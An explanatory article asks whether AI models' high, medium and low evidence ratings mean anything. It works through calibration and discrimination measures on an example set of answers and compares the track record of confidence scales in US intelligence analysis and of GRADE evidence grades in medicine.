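# Do AI models' high, medium and low evidence ratings track anything real?

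## What an evidence rating claims and how to test it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Many people now ask these models factual questions, and some also ask for an evidence rating, which is a label, usually high, medium or low, for how strong the evidence for the answer is. The words are borrowed from intelligence agencies, which attach confidence levels to their assessments, and from medicine and the UN climate panel, which have their own scales for bodies of research (medicine uses a system called GRADE). A model can print the same words without doing any of the work those fields do to assign them, so we need to test whether its ratings carry information.

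Before anyone can test an evidence rating, they have to decide what it means. Suppose a model writes, "New York State has 62 counties. Evidence: high." One reader will take the rating as a claim about correctness, meaning that 62 is the right number. Another will take it as a claim about source quality, meaning that the answer rests on good documents, such as a state government page rather than an anonymous forum post. A third will take it as a claim about retrieval support, meaning that the model looked up the answer and found text that gives the number 62. Often all three claims are true, and then it doesn't matter which one the reader had in mind.

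### Correctness, source quality and retrieval support

The three can differ because of how many answering systems work. In retrieval-augmented generation, software runs a search based on the user's question and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, alongside the question. The model then writes an answer, often with citations. It can also use what it learned in training, so an answer may come from the passages, from training or from both, and the wording seldom shows which.

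The counties question appears in a survey in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), which describes a chatbot that correctly answers 62 and then meets a source that gives 72. If the chatbot keeps to 62, the retrieved text contradicts its answer, so "evidence: high" would be accurate as a rating of correctness but not of retrieval support. If the chatbot had not searched, there would be no source to rate. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), which covers question answering in Modern Greek, scores correctness and support separately because of such cases, and treats a correct answer recited from memory as the failure that retrieval systems are meant to prevent.

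An answer can be fully supported by the sources a model retrieves and still be wrong. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) describes an incident in which BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post of invented facts that presented him as a champion hot dog eater. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews soon repeated them as true. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain points out that a search engine at least sends people to the page itself, where they may suspect that its owner is biased. A "high" rating on the chatbots' answer would have been accurate only as a description of retrieval support.

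Good sources do not guarantee a correct answer either. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the question "When was the novel 1984 written?" and a document that correctly gives its publication year as 1949. A model that answers "1949" is wrong because, according to the paper, Orwell wrote the novel in 1948. Whether the document supports the answer depends on how strict the checker is, since the title and year match but the year is that of publication. For the paper's dataset of 93,322 sentences from answers to search-engine queries, annotators first judged whether each sentence agreed with the documents. A separate annotator, who could search the web, then judged whether it was true. The scheme allows for all four combinations, including a true sentence that disagrees with misleading documents.

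That leaves source quality and retrieval support, which have been measured on a large scale. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities to ten models with web search and examined 761,495 of the resulting citations. They scored whether each source's type suited the field of the question (a personal blog may do for cooking, but not for medicine) and, separately, how faithfully the citing sentence reflected the page. An older OpenAI model, gpt-5, chose unsuitable sources in only 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented its sources in 42.3%. For Anthropic's claude-haiku, the rates were 30.1% unsuitable and 12.3% misrepresented. Across all ten models, they were 27.1% and 30.6%. If the two failures were independent, about 8.3% of citations would show both, but the shares that Seo and colleagues report imply about 6.6%. A citation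 with one failure is therefore, if anything, slightly less likely to have the other, and a single label could not convey both. The suitability score covers only the type of publication, not whether the particular page is right, and the team could download only 58.3% of the cited pages, with forums missing most often.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) tells human raters to ignore whether a source is correct or trustworthy when they judge support, and leaves the question of source quality to a separate task. A model told only to "rate the evidence" has no such guidance.

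### Probability and weight of evidence

A further difficulty is that the amount of evidence for a claim is separate from the claim's probability. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses and another has never been tossed. The sensible probability of heads on the next toss is one half for both, but there is a great deal of evidence behind the first figure and almost none behind the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1921 that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but always adds to what he called the weight of the argument. Hill (2019) makes the same point with two urns of black and white balls, one known from two draws and the other from a million. Peden (2018) notes that lawyers use "weight of evidence" to mean the balance between the two sides rather than the amount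 of evidence.

A million tosses of a coin can leave the probability of heads at one half, where it stood before, and still affect other bets. The probability of two heads in a row is one quarter for the well-tested coin but not for an untested one, because a first head would be evidence about the untested coin. The statistician Jimmie Savage gave this answer to the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought in 1958 that such cases refuted the idea of probability as a degree of belief, because the tosses seemed to count for nothing. *Bayesian issues in the 1950s* (Stigler, 2024) reprints Savage's answer.

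Suppose that, before any tosses, every possible bias of the coin is equally plausible. The probability of two heads in a row is then 1/3 for the untested coin and 0.250 for the tested one. After one more head, the probability of another rises from 0.50 to 0.67 for the untested coin, but only from 0.500 to 0.5005 for the tested one. On this view, weight is the degree to which a probability stays the same when new evidence arrives.

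The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that resistance to change, though real, does not explain why it would be reasonable to prefer a bet on the tested coin. Some philosophers represent the untested coin by the whole range of probabilities from 0 to 1 and the tested coin by the single point 0.5. But the width of the range is a poor measure of weight, because two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other supply plenty of evidence and still leave the range wide. So a tester has no agreed number against which to check "evidence: high" in the sense of weight.

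This matters because most tests score labels against correct answers. A model might write "The next toss will be heads. Evidence: high" before every toss of the well-tested coin. The label accurately reports the amount of evidence, but the prediction is wrong half the time, so a tester with an answer key will call the model overconfident. Conversely, one look at a birth certificate is very little evidence by quantity, but it nearly always gives the right date. Intelligence analysts are supposed to avoid this confusion by stating likelihood and confidence separately, whereas a single label has to convey both.

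### The measures, with 200 answers worked through

Correctness is the easiest target to score because it only requires questions with known answers. Suppose a model answers 200 such questions, rates each answer, and gets 150 (75%) right. The calibration error calculation further down uses the last two columns of the table.

| Label | Answers | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy | Assigned number | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
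| High | 160 | 128 | 32 | 80% | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Medium | 30 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Low | 10 | 4 | 6 | 40% | 0.25 | 0.15 |

**Accuracy per label** is the share of answers under a label that are correct. Here it falls in the right order, from 80% for "high" to 60% for "medium" and 40% for "low", and a developer could truthfully advertise that "high" answers are right twice as often as "low" ones. But accuracy is hard to estimate for labels that a model rarely uses. The 40% comes from four correct answers out of ten, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74%, so the data do not rule out that "low" answers are as good as "medium" ones.

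**Calibration** is agreement between a stated level of confidence and the share of correct answers at that level. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of answers with a confidence of 0.45, which should be right 45 times in 100. Words have no number attached, so the tester must supply one, either by rule of thumb or from surveys of what people understand by the words. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) counts low as 0.25, medium as 0.50 and high as 0.75, and the table uses the same values.

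**Expected calibration error (ECE)** averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving each group of answers a weight in proportion to its size:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − confidence of group|

For numerical confidence, the tester first has to group the answers; *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) uses ten groups of equal width by default. With three labels, the groups already exist. The ECE in the example is 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0625, or about 6 percentage points. But if the tester decides that "high" means 0.95 and "low" means 0.05, the same answers with the same labels have an ECE of 0.15. An ECE for verbal labels therefore depends partly on the numbers the tester assigns to them, and two such figures are comparable only if both teams assigned the same numbers.

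The **Brier score** works answer by answer. It is the average squared distance between the confidence p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × sum of (p − y)²

A lower score is better. The example scores 0.181, while someone who ignored the labels and put 0.75, the overall accuracy, on every answer would score 0.188. The lowest score possible with these labels is 0.176, which comes from giving each label its actual accuracy (0.80, 0.60 and 0.40), so the labels remove at most about 6% of the squared error.

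**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a correct answer, picked at random, has a higher rating than a wrong answer picked at random, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = (pairs in which the correct answer rates higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (correct answers × wrong answers)

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the ratings separate correct from wrong answers perfectly. Pairing each correct answer in the example with each wrong one gives 150 × 50 = 7,500 pairs. The correct answer is rated high and the wrong one medium or low in 128 × 18 = 2,304 pairs, and the correct answer is rated medium and the wrong one low in 18 × 6 = 108. The correct answer therefore has the higher rating in 2,412 pairs. The ratings tie in 128 × 32 + 18 × 12 + 4 × 6 = 4,336 pairs, and each tie counts as half, which adds 2,168.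 The AUROC is (2,412 + 2,168) ÷ 7,500 = 0.61.

That AUROC is not far above guessing, even though the labels' accuracies fall in perfect order. The main reason is that 160 of the 200 answers share one label, so well over half of all pairs are ties. If the model had spread its labels evenly and each label had kept its accuracy, the AUROC would be 0.69. The rest of the shortfall comes from overlap between the labels, since "high" answers are wrong one time in five and "low" answers are right two times in five. A reader who trusts only answers labelled "high" raises their chance of getting a correct one from 75% to 80%, but still meets 32 of the 50 wrong answers.

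The treatment of ties matters when comparing results from different studies. The formula printed in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts only the pairs in which the correct answer scores strictly higher. This hardly matters when confidence is finely graded, but with the three labels above the formula would give 0.32, which would look much worse than guessing.

A model can also have good calibration but poor discrimination, or the reverse. As Wang and colleagues note, a model that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, has an ECE of zero, but readers can't use its ratings to tell which answers are more likely to be right. They found something close to this on DROP, a reading comprehension test that requires some calculation, where one model they had trained to state its confidence reached an ECE of 2.3% with an AUROC of about 0.59. Another model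 might rank its answers well but state too high a confidence for every one. AUROC would not detect this, because it depends only on the order of the ratings, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains. For the same reason, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC for confidence that models state themselves, which is often on the wrong scale. The case for AUROC is even stronger for coarse labels, which have no numerical scale.

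AUROC can be calculated for targets other than correctness. A tester can replace "correct" and "wrong" with "supported" and "unsupported", or with "good source" and "poor source". The same 200 labels may then score well against one target and poorly against another.

**Cohen's kappa** is for a different comparison, in which an expert has graded the same items on the same scale and the question is whether the two sets of grades agree. It corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

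kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a panel grades the 200 answers, uses the three labels in the same proportions as the model, and agrees with it on 150 of them, or 75%. Two graders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 66.5% of the time (0.80² + 0.15² + 0.05²), so kappa is only 0.25, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Weighted versions of kappa count a disagreement between high and low as worse than one between high and medium. Seo and colleagues used kappa to check the language model that judged their citations against human annotators, and got values from 0.79 to 0.88. Kappa measures agreement, not truth, so a model that copies an expert's mistakes will score well.

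### How researchers obtain ratings and test them

The simplest way to get a rating is to ask for one in the prompt. Wang and colleagues instruct the model to give exactly one of low, medium or high, where low means the answer is likely incorrect, medium means it is uncertain, and high means it is likely correct. These definitions make the rating a judgment of correctness. Developers can also build the rating into a template that the model fills in for every answer, or into a longer report with a grade beside each finding. If the template has only a field named "evidence", the model has to interpret the word itself, and may do so differently each time. Researchers can also train a model to add ratings unprompted. Ulmer and colleagues collected 53 publications since 2022 on models that express uncertainty in language, and found that most rely on prompting and ask only for numbers. We therefore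 have to infer much of what we know about "high", "medium" and "low" from studies of percentages.

Some researchers check the ratings against benchmark answer keys, and others check them against the grades that experts gave the same body of research. Some replace a sound source among the retrieved documents with a poor one and see whether the rating changes. Others compare the rating with the probabilities the model computes for its own words, or with whether the model later withdraws its answer or bets on it when given the option. In training experiments, researchers reward a model for accurate ratings and measure how far the accuracy carries over to new questions.

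## Confidence levels in intelligence analysis and their record

US intelligence analysts rate the soundness of their judgments as high, moderate or low, and separately state how likely an event is. They have training and written rules for both tasks, so their labels should be informative if any such labels are.

### How the scale arose

The agencies began with words for likelihood. Sherman Kent worked on the National Intelligence Estimates, the joint assessments that US agencies write for senior officials. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls a March 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording,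 and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. With one of them, Max Foster, he drew up a table of five terms, from "almost certainly not" (about 7%) to "almost certain" (about 93%).

Kent's table expresses odds but not confidence, so a reader can't tell whether a 75% estimate rests on thorough research or a hunch. In one of his examples, a briefing officer reports that an airfield is "almost certainly" military, because only military aircraft are parked there and the support buildings match those of known bases. The officer adds that the country will "probably" lengthen the runways, which Kent describes as a judgment made almost without evidence. Analysts can show that evidence is thin only by giving lower odds or, when they can't give any odds, by using the bare word "possible".

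*If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how the Defense Intelligence Agency tried to separate probability from confidence in January 1976. Its analysts gave a percentage for the probability that a judgment was valid and a letter (A, B or C) for their confidence in the source material. The agency then surveyed 750 readers, of whom 128 replied. Most liked the percentages but showed little enthusiasm for the letters. In July the agency dropped the letters, but it kept using the percentages for at least another year. With so few replies, the survey is weak evidence of why readers didn't value a separate rating of sources.

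Explicit confidence levels became more common in estimates from 2000 to 2002, but they were not defined. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq stated with "high confidence" that the country was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs and expanding some of them. The US invaded in 2003 and searched for the weapons but did not find them. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that "high confidence" could have meant that the claim was about 90% likely to be true, or that it was about 60% likely and most analysts agreed on that figure. They found little discussion at the time of which meaning was intended. Michael Morell, later deputy director of the CIA, wrote that the analysts' biggest mistake was failing to ask themselves rigorously how confident they were.

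Congress responded in 2004 with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which requires reviews of whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty or confidence. In 2007 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive required analysts to state their level of confidence and explain the basis for it, but it did not define the levels. According to a National Intelligence University paper written in 2019 and released by ODNI in 2024, agencies then wrote their own definitions, and senior readers were confused when a report put a likelihood term and a confidence level in the same sentence. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director at ODNI, ordered the most prominent reports to state the two separately.

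That separation became a rule in the second version of the directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). It also fixed seven likelihood terms, each with an alternative wording and a range:

| Likelihood term | Alternative | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
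| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive has no such table for confidence. It allows an analyst's confidence to rest on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analyst's understanding of the topic. It gives no criteria for choosing between high, moderate and low. ODNI has amended the directive since 2015, but the changes concern annual training and the ombuds office that hears complaints about biased analysis. A Federation of American Scientists list of directives, which includes 2025 amendments to others, still dates this one January 2015.

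### The criteria for high, moderate and low

The best-known criteria come from the National Intelligence Council, the body responsible for the estimates. Since 2005 it has explained its terms in a text box, which Marchio reproduces:

| Level | What it generally means |
|---|---|
| High | The information is of high quality, and/or the nature of the issue makes a solid judgment possible |
| Moderate | The information is credibly sourced and plausible, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher level |
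| Low | The information is of questionable credibility or plausibility, or too fragmented or poorly corroborated for solid inferences, or there are significant concerns about the source |

These criteria are mostly about source quality and corroboration, but the "and/or" allows high confidence without high-quality information if the question is easy enough. Plausibility is also close to likelihood, which analysts are supposed to rate on the other scale. High-confidence judgments can still be wrong, according to the box, but it gives no expected error rate, so an analyst whose high-confidence judgments failed half the time would not have broken any of its rules.

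The National Intelligence University paper found that most agencies had adopted the council's three levels but disagreed on the criteria. All of them put the most emphasis on the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions a judgment needed, how hard the question was, or whether an adversary might be deceiving the analysts. Two reports could therefore carry the same label for different reasons, and readers could not tell. One analyst in an internal discussion suggested that the agencies were trying to fit ideas that need at least two scales onto one.

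The paper also says that most products appear to default to "moderate". It gives no count, so this is an impression from people who know the reports well rather than a measurement. If it is right, most judgments share one label, which limits discrimination, as in the worked example. Analysts have a reason to choose "moderate", since it is the hardest label to criticise afterwards.

The paper's most important conclusion is that years of revised guidance had not shown that confidence levels accurately convey how uncertain a judgment is. This conclusion is about a lack of evidence, so it leaves open whether the levels work. The paper also discusses whether the agencies should use them at all, and sets out four options: better guidance, a more rigorous scale, a replacement, or no change.

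A 2007 estimate on Iran shows how analysts used the scale after the reforms. They judged "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the autumn of 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*. That phrase has no likelihood term, so readers must also take the confidence level as a statement about probability. The analysts also judged, with moderate-to-high confidence, that Iran was at least keeping open the option of developing nuclear weapons. An account published by the CIA says this second judgment was lost in the public furor.

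### Near-certainty with low confidence

Some specialists doubt that confidence can be separated from likelihood. In 2008, a writer on Arms Control Wonk, a blog about nuclear weapons, did not think that the new confidence levels were independent of the likelihood terms beside them. The university paper similarly calls it nonsensical for analysts to judge, with low confidence, that an invented country will "almost certainly" invade its neighbour tomorrow.

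In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden told George W. Bush with low confidence that a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was part of a weapons program, although he had no real doubt that it was. Friedman and Zeckhauser take the case from Hayden's memoirs. He gave the low rating because his analysts couldn't find the other parts that such a program would need, such as a plant to reprocess the fuel. Bush replied that his policy on pre-emptive attack required an imminent threat, which a low-confidence estimate could hardly justify, and he decided not to strike. Israel destroyed the site later that year.

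Hayden's combination makes sense if the certainty came from general reasoning about what the site could be for, and the low confidence reflected how little direct evidence there was of a weapons program. The university paper's example is harder to defend, because it is hard to see how anyone could be almost sure of an invasion tomorrow without strong evidence about the invader's plans. So the two ratings can differ, but how far depends on the question.

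Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that "confidence" covers three different things. They define these using second-order uncertainty, or how much credibility an analyst gives each possible probability. An analyst would give nearly all the credibility to probabilities near 50% for the well-tested coin, but spread it over the whole range for the untested one.

**Reliability of available evidence** is how much a judgment rests on facts about the case instead of the analyst's prior beliefs. One doctor may tell a patient that she is very unlikely to have a rare disease because few people have it, and another may tell her the same because a long series of tests came back negative. Both may give the same probability, but only the second doctor has evidence about this patient. Friedman and Zeckhauser would measure reliability by comparing the analyst's second-order uncertainty with what it would have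 been if the analyst had started with no opinion. The smaller the difference, the less the judgment depends on prior belief.

**Range of reasonable opinion** is how far informed people could differ about the right probability. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, the head of the CIA team hunting him put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95%, while Morell put it at 60%. When President Obama asked about the gap, Morell explained that counterterrorism officers trusted their methods after a run of successes, whereas he had seen circumstantial evidence fail in Iraq. People who share a strong assumption may agree even without good evidence, while climate researchers can work from detailed simulations and still reach quite different figures.

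**Responsiveness to new information** is how much an analyst expects the probability to move with further study, given the time and resources available. Confidence in this sense is high when the probability is unlikely to move much. This is close to the idea of weight as the stability of a probability, but it also depends on what anyone can find out in practice. The chance of a war between the US and China by 2030 is speculative and widely disputed, but a few more weeks of study would probably not shift an expert's estimate much. An analyst asked for a single confidence level could therefore defend "low" under the first two meanings and "high" under this one.

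The distinction affected both presidents' decisions. In autumn 2010 there were still ways to learn more about the compound in Pakistan, and Obama told his officials to try them. By spring 2011 they had run out of options, and he ordered the raid even though nobody had identified the person inside. The reactor at al-Kibar was years from producing material for a weapon, and there were still ways to learn more about it, so waiting carried little risk. Friedman and Zeckhauser regard the evidence on al-Kibar as more reliable than the evidence on the compound, so "low confidence" in Hayden's briefing did not mean that the case was weaker than others on which a president has acted.

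### Whether people can tell the three meanings apart

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested their scheme on 223 officials at the National War College, a US school for mid-career officers and civilian staff. Each official read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel after a reported terrorist plot. In the hostage case, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in the building at either 60% or 75%. The descriptions also varied in how much reliable evidence the analysts had (little or a large amount), how much they disagreed (minimally or significantly), and whether they believed more investigation could substantially change their estimate. Each official saw a randomly chosen version of each detail. The officials then answered questions on a seven-point scale, including whether to approve the operation and whether to gather more information first.

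All four details affected the answers. Support for action depended on the probability, the amount of disagreement and the responsiveness to new information, while the effect of reliable evidence narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Responsiveness affected willingness to wait twice as much as any other answer. When the analysts said that more study could change their estimate, officials wanted to wait whether the analysts disagreed a lot (5.32 out of 7) or a little (5.19). When more study was unlikely to help, it mattered much more whether the analysts disagreed a lot (5.01) or a little (4.31). Officials given only a "low confidence" rating would not have known whether waiting might help.

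The second experiment tested whether untrained people could produce the three ratings themselves. Friedman and Zeckhauser recruited 1,000 people online and gave each ten political questions from a list of twenty, such as whether Britain would formally leave the European Union by the end of 2016. Participants gave a probability, then rated on five-point scales how well they could defend it with reliable information, whether reasonable people could differ, and whether further study might change their answer. They gave the same rating on all three scales only 17% of the time, and in 25% of cases the ratings differed by at least three points. Correlations between the scales ranged from 0.27 to 0.53.

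Careless answers would also make the ratings differ, so Friedman and Zeckhauser checked whether the differences followed a pattern. After they controlled for the probability and the other two ratings, 65% of the effects for individual questions were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. For example, on Hillary Clinton's chances of becoming president, people reported unusually good evidence and views that were unlikely to change, but also more room for disagreement than usual.

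Both experiments show that people can use the distinctions, but not that their ratings are right. The hostage case was invented, so there was no outcome to check the ratings against. The political questions had outcomes, but the paper reports how the ratings varied, not whether forecasts with higher ratings came true more often.

### How accurate the underlying judgments are

The main studies of accuracy in this field all score probabilities, either as numbers or as likelihood terms, and none of those described below scores high, moderate and low confidence against outcomes. Doing so would require past judgments that each had both a likelihood term and a confidence level. The right test would also depend on what "high confidence" means, which the agencies have not agreed on. If it means good evidence, then events called "likely" with high confidence should happen 55% to 80% of the time, and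 the rate for those called "likely" with low confidence should be further from that range. If it means that new information will not change the judgment, the researcher should instead check how much analysts later revised their estimates.

Scores for analysts' probabilities still show how well they do on the half of the task that someone can check. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts expressed probabilities using nine values from 0 to 10 out of 10, which appeared only in internal versions of their reports. Two outside experts judged whether each event had happened. As a check, both coded the same 50 forecasts, and they agreed on 90% of them.

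The analysts' forecasts were very accurate, with 94% on the correct side of 50%. Their AUROC, which measures how well forecasts separate events from non-events, was 0.94, and senior analysts scored somewhat higher than junior ones (0.951 against 0.909). Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for giving every event the same probability, equal to the overall share that happened. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, since likely events happened more often than they said and unlikely ones less often. They were more underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers, which fits the idea that analysts are cautious when mistakes have serious consequences.

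Forecasts that are too cautious are easy to correct. Mandel and Barnes moved each forecast to a more extreme value on the analysts' own scale, so that 75% became 90% and 90% became 100%. This reduced the typical gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They chose the correction using the same forecasts on which they scored it, so it might do less well on new ones, and they warn other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own record.

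The scored forecasts are also only a selection of what the analysts wrote. About 16% of the unconditional forecasts had no number because they used words such as "could" or "might", and about 20% of those with a number were too vague for the coders to tell whether the event had happened. The Brier score rose only to 0.090 when Mandel and Barnes added the forecasts with unclear outcomes, and it was 0.097 when they counted "could" and "might" as 50%. The result is therefore fairly robust, at least for this one division, whose manager reviewed its forecasts.

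Ordinary reports are much harder to score because they don't give numerical probabilities. In 2018 Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared US intelligence reports with a prediction market, where analysts on a classified network traded shares in possible events and the price served as a probability. They drew 99 questions from the reports, and five other analysts inferred the probabilities implied by the reports they were given. The market's probabilities were on average 11.4 percentage points closer to what happened than the inferred ones.

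Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, objects that the inferred figures may say more about the five readers than about the reports. The readers had given their own forecasts just before they inferred the reports', and the two sets had a correlation of 0.52. That alone doesn't prove his point, because a reader and a report that both know the subject ought to agree to some extent. His comparison of Brier scores is more telling:

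| Forecast | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Inferred from the report | 0.252 |
| Readers' own, after reading the report | 0.150 |

The readers were about as accurate as the market when they worked alone, and did worse only when they had to say what a report implied. Their own forecasts after reading the reports were slightly better than the market's, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.087). Much of the error in the forecasts attributed to the reports probably came from turning prose into a number, because reports that forecast so poorly seem unlikely to leave their readers so well informed. The study can't establish how accurate the reports were. It also provides no evidence about their confidence levels, because the readers gave a single probability for each question.

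The largest study, Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), had the opposite result to the Canadian one. It collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partners. Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials rated 90% likely were true about 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. The average Brier score was 0.280, which is worse than the 0.250 from answering 50% to everything. About 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain on every question.

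Friedman had some officials answer in the agencies' own likelihood terms instead of numbers, but this did not help. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, while Directive 203 defines that term as 95% to 99%. Statements they gave a "remote" chance were true 12% of the time, while the directive's maximum for that term is 5%. Statements rated more likely were true more often, so the terms carried some information about truth, but anyone who took them at their official values would have been badly misled.

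Part of the gap between the two studies comes from how people made the judgments. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew, consulted colleagues, and had to defend each forecast to a manager. Friedman's officials answered a quick survey on many subjects, and he presents the results as measuring intuition, not finished intelligence. The choice of questions may also matter. The Canadians forecast what came up in their work, while survey writers may favour questions with surprising answers, and people are usually more overconfident on hard questions. Judgments stated at 90% were almost always correct in the Canadian reports but correct only slightly more than half the time in the survey, so readers can't interpret such a figure without knowing how it was produced.

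Friedman also tested a brief training. Before answering, a random group of officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and would have done better with less certainty. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the others. About 91% of the improvement came from greater caution rather than from a better ability to tell true statements from false ones. Even with the training, the officials did worse on average than if they had answered 50% every time.

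## Evidence grades in medicine and climate science and their record

Medical reviewers, unlike the US intelligence agencies, share written rules for choosing between high, moderate and low ratings. The rules are part of a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which also has a fourth level, very low. Reviewers apply GRADE to all the studies they have found on a question, and researchers have tested whether the grades predict what later studies find.

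### How reviewers arrive at a grade

Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, set out a simplified version of the rules. Randomised controlled trials, which use chance to decide who gets a treatment, start at high. Observational studies start at low, because people who get a treatment in ordinary life may differ from those who don't in ways that statistical adjustment can't fully remove. Reviewers then look for five reasons to lower the grade:

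- risk of bias, such as patients knowing which treatment they received
- inconsistency, when studies give different results for no clear reason
- indirectness, when studies cover different patients or outcomes from those in the question
- imprecision, when the range of plausible effects is too wide
- publication bias, when studies with unwelcome results may be missing

Each reason can lower the rating by one or two levels, according to *Methods for the Development of Healthcare Practice Recommendations*. The rating for observational evidence can also go up if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if any remaining bias would have made the effect look smaller. *An overview of the GRADE approach and a peek at the future* gives the example of insulin for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. No randomised trial has compared insulin with no insulin, but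 the evidence is still rated high because the benefit is so large, rapid and consistent.

Each outcome gets its own grade. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, illustrate this with trials of compression stockings on long flights:

| Outcome | Result with stockings | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep vein clots without symptoms | About a tenth of the risk | High | No serious concerns |
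| Clots in surface veins | A little under half the risk | Moderate | The data do not rule out a small increase |
| Swelling | 4.7 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10 | Low | Unvalidated measurement, made without blinding |

A single grade for the question "Do flight stockings work?" would therefore be wrong for two of these three outcomes.

The rules leave a lot to judgment. To decide whether a study as a whole has a high risk of bias, reviewers have to choose how many flaws are too many. Guyatt and colleagues cite three reviews that set the limit at one, two and three flaws respectively, and doubt that anyone can settle the right number, because nobody knows how often a risk of bias produces actual bias. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE*, a page of answers to users' questions, describes the ratings as raters' "educated, thoughtful gestalts".

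A "high" rating used to mean that further research was very unlikely to change reviewers' confidence in the estimate, a definition that *Physical activity, diet and other behavioural interventions for improving cognition* still uses. It now means that reviewers are very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate. The older definition is easier to check because it is a forecast about research, and new studies keep arriving.

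### Whether graded estimates stay the same

The main test is *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* by Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015). They started with 50 bodies of evidence that reviewers at Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical research, had graded as high. Each contained more than eight randomised trials. They then pooled only the earliest trials, such as the first four or the first six. This gave 160 sets of evidence, each resembling what a reviewer might have seen before the later trials came out.

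Thirteen professional reviewers graded these sets, two to each, without knowing the final result. They used a US version of GRADE whose lowest level is "insufficient". An estimate counted as stable if it was similar in size to the final one and its statistical significance had not changed. The team tried three definitions of "similar".

Gartlehner and colleagues used a C index, another name for AUROC, to measure how well the grades separated stable estimates from unstable ones. It was 0.57, 0.56 and 0.58 under the three definitions, only slightly better than guessing. Ties were a smaller problem than in the worked example with 200 answers. Given the spread of grades, about a third of pairs would tie, and in the rest the stable estimate had the better grade only about 60% of the time.

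The two reviewers of each set also agreed only moderately, scoring 0.56 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Six of the thirteen reviewers had used GRADE in no more than five reviews, so more experienced graders might agree more often. Still, a model asked to reproduce these grades could disagree with one reviewer about as often as a second reviewer does.

The team tested calibration by comparing results with an earlier survey of what 208 experts expected each grade to mean. The experts expected at least 86% of high-grade estimates to remain stable, but only 71% to 76% did. They expected no more than 33% of "insufficient" estimates to remain stable, but 54% did even under the strictest definition of stability. Moderate grades matched expectations.

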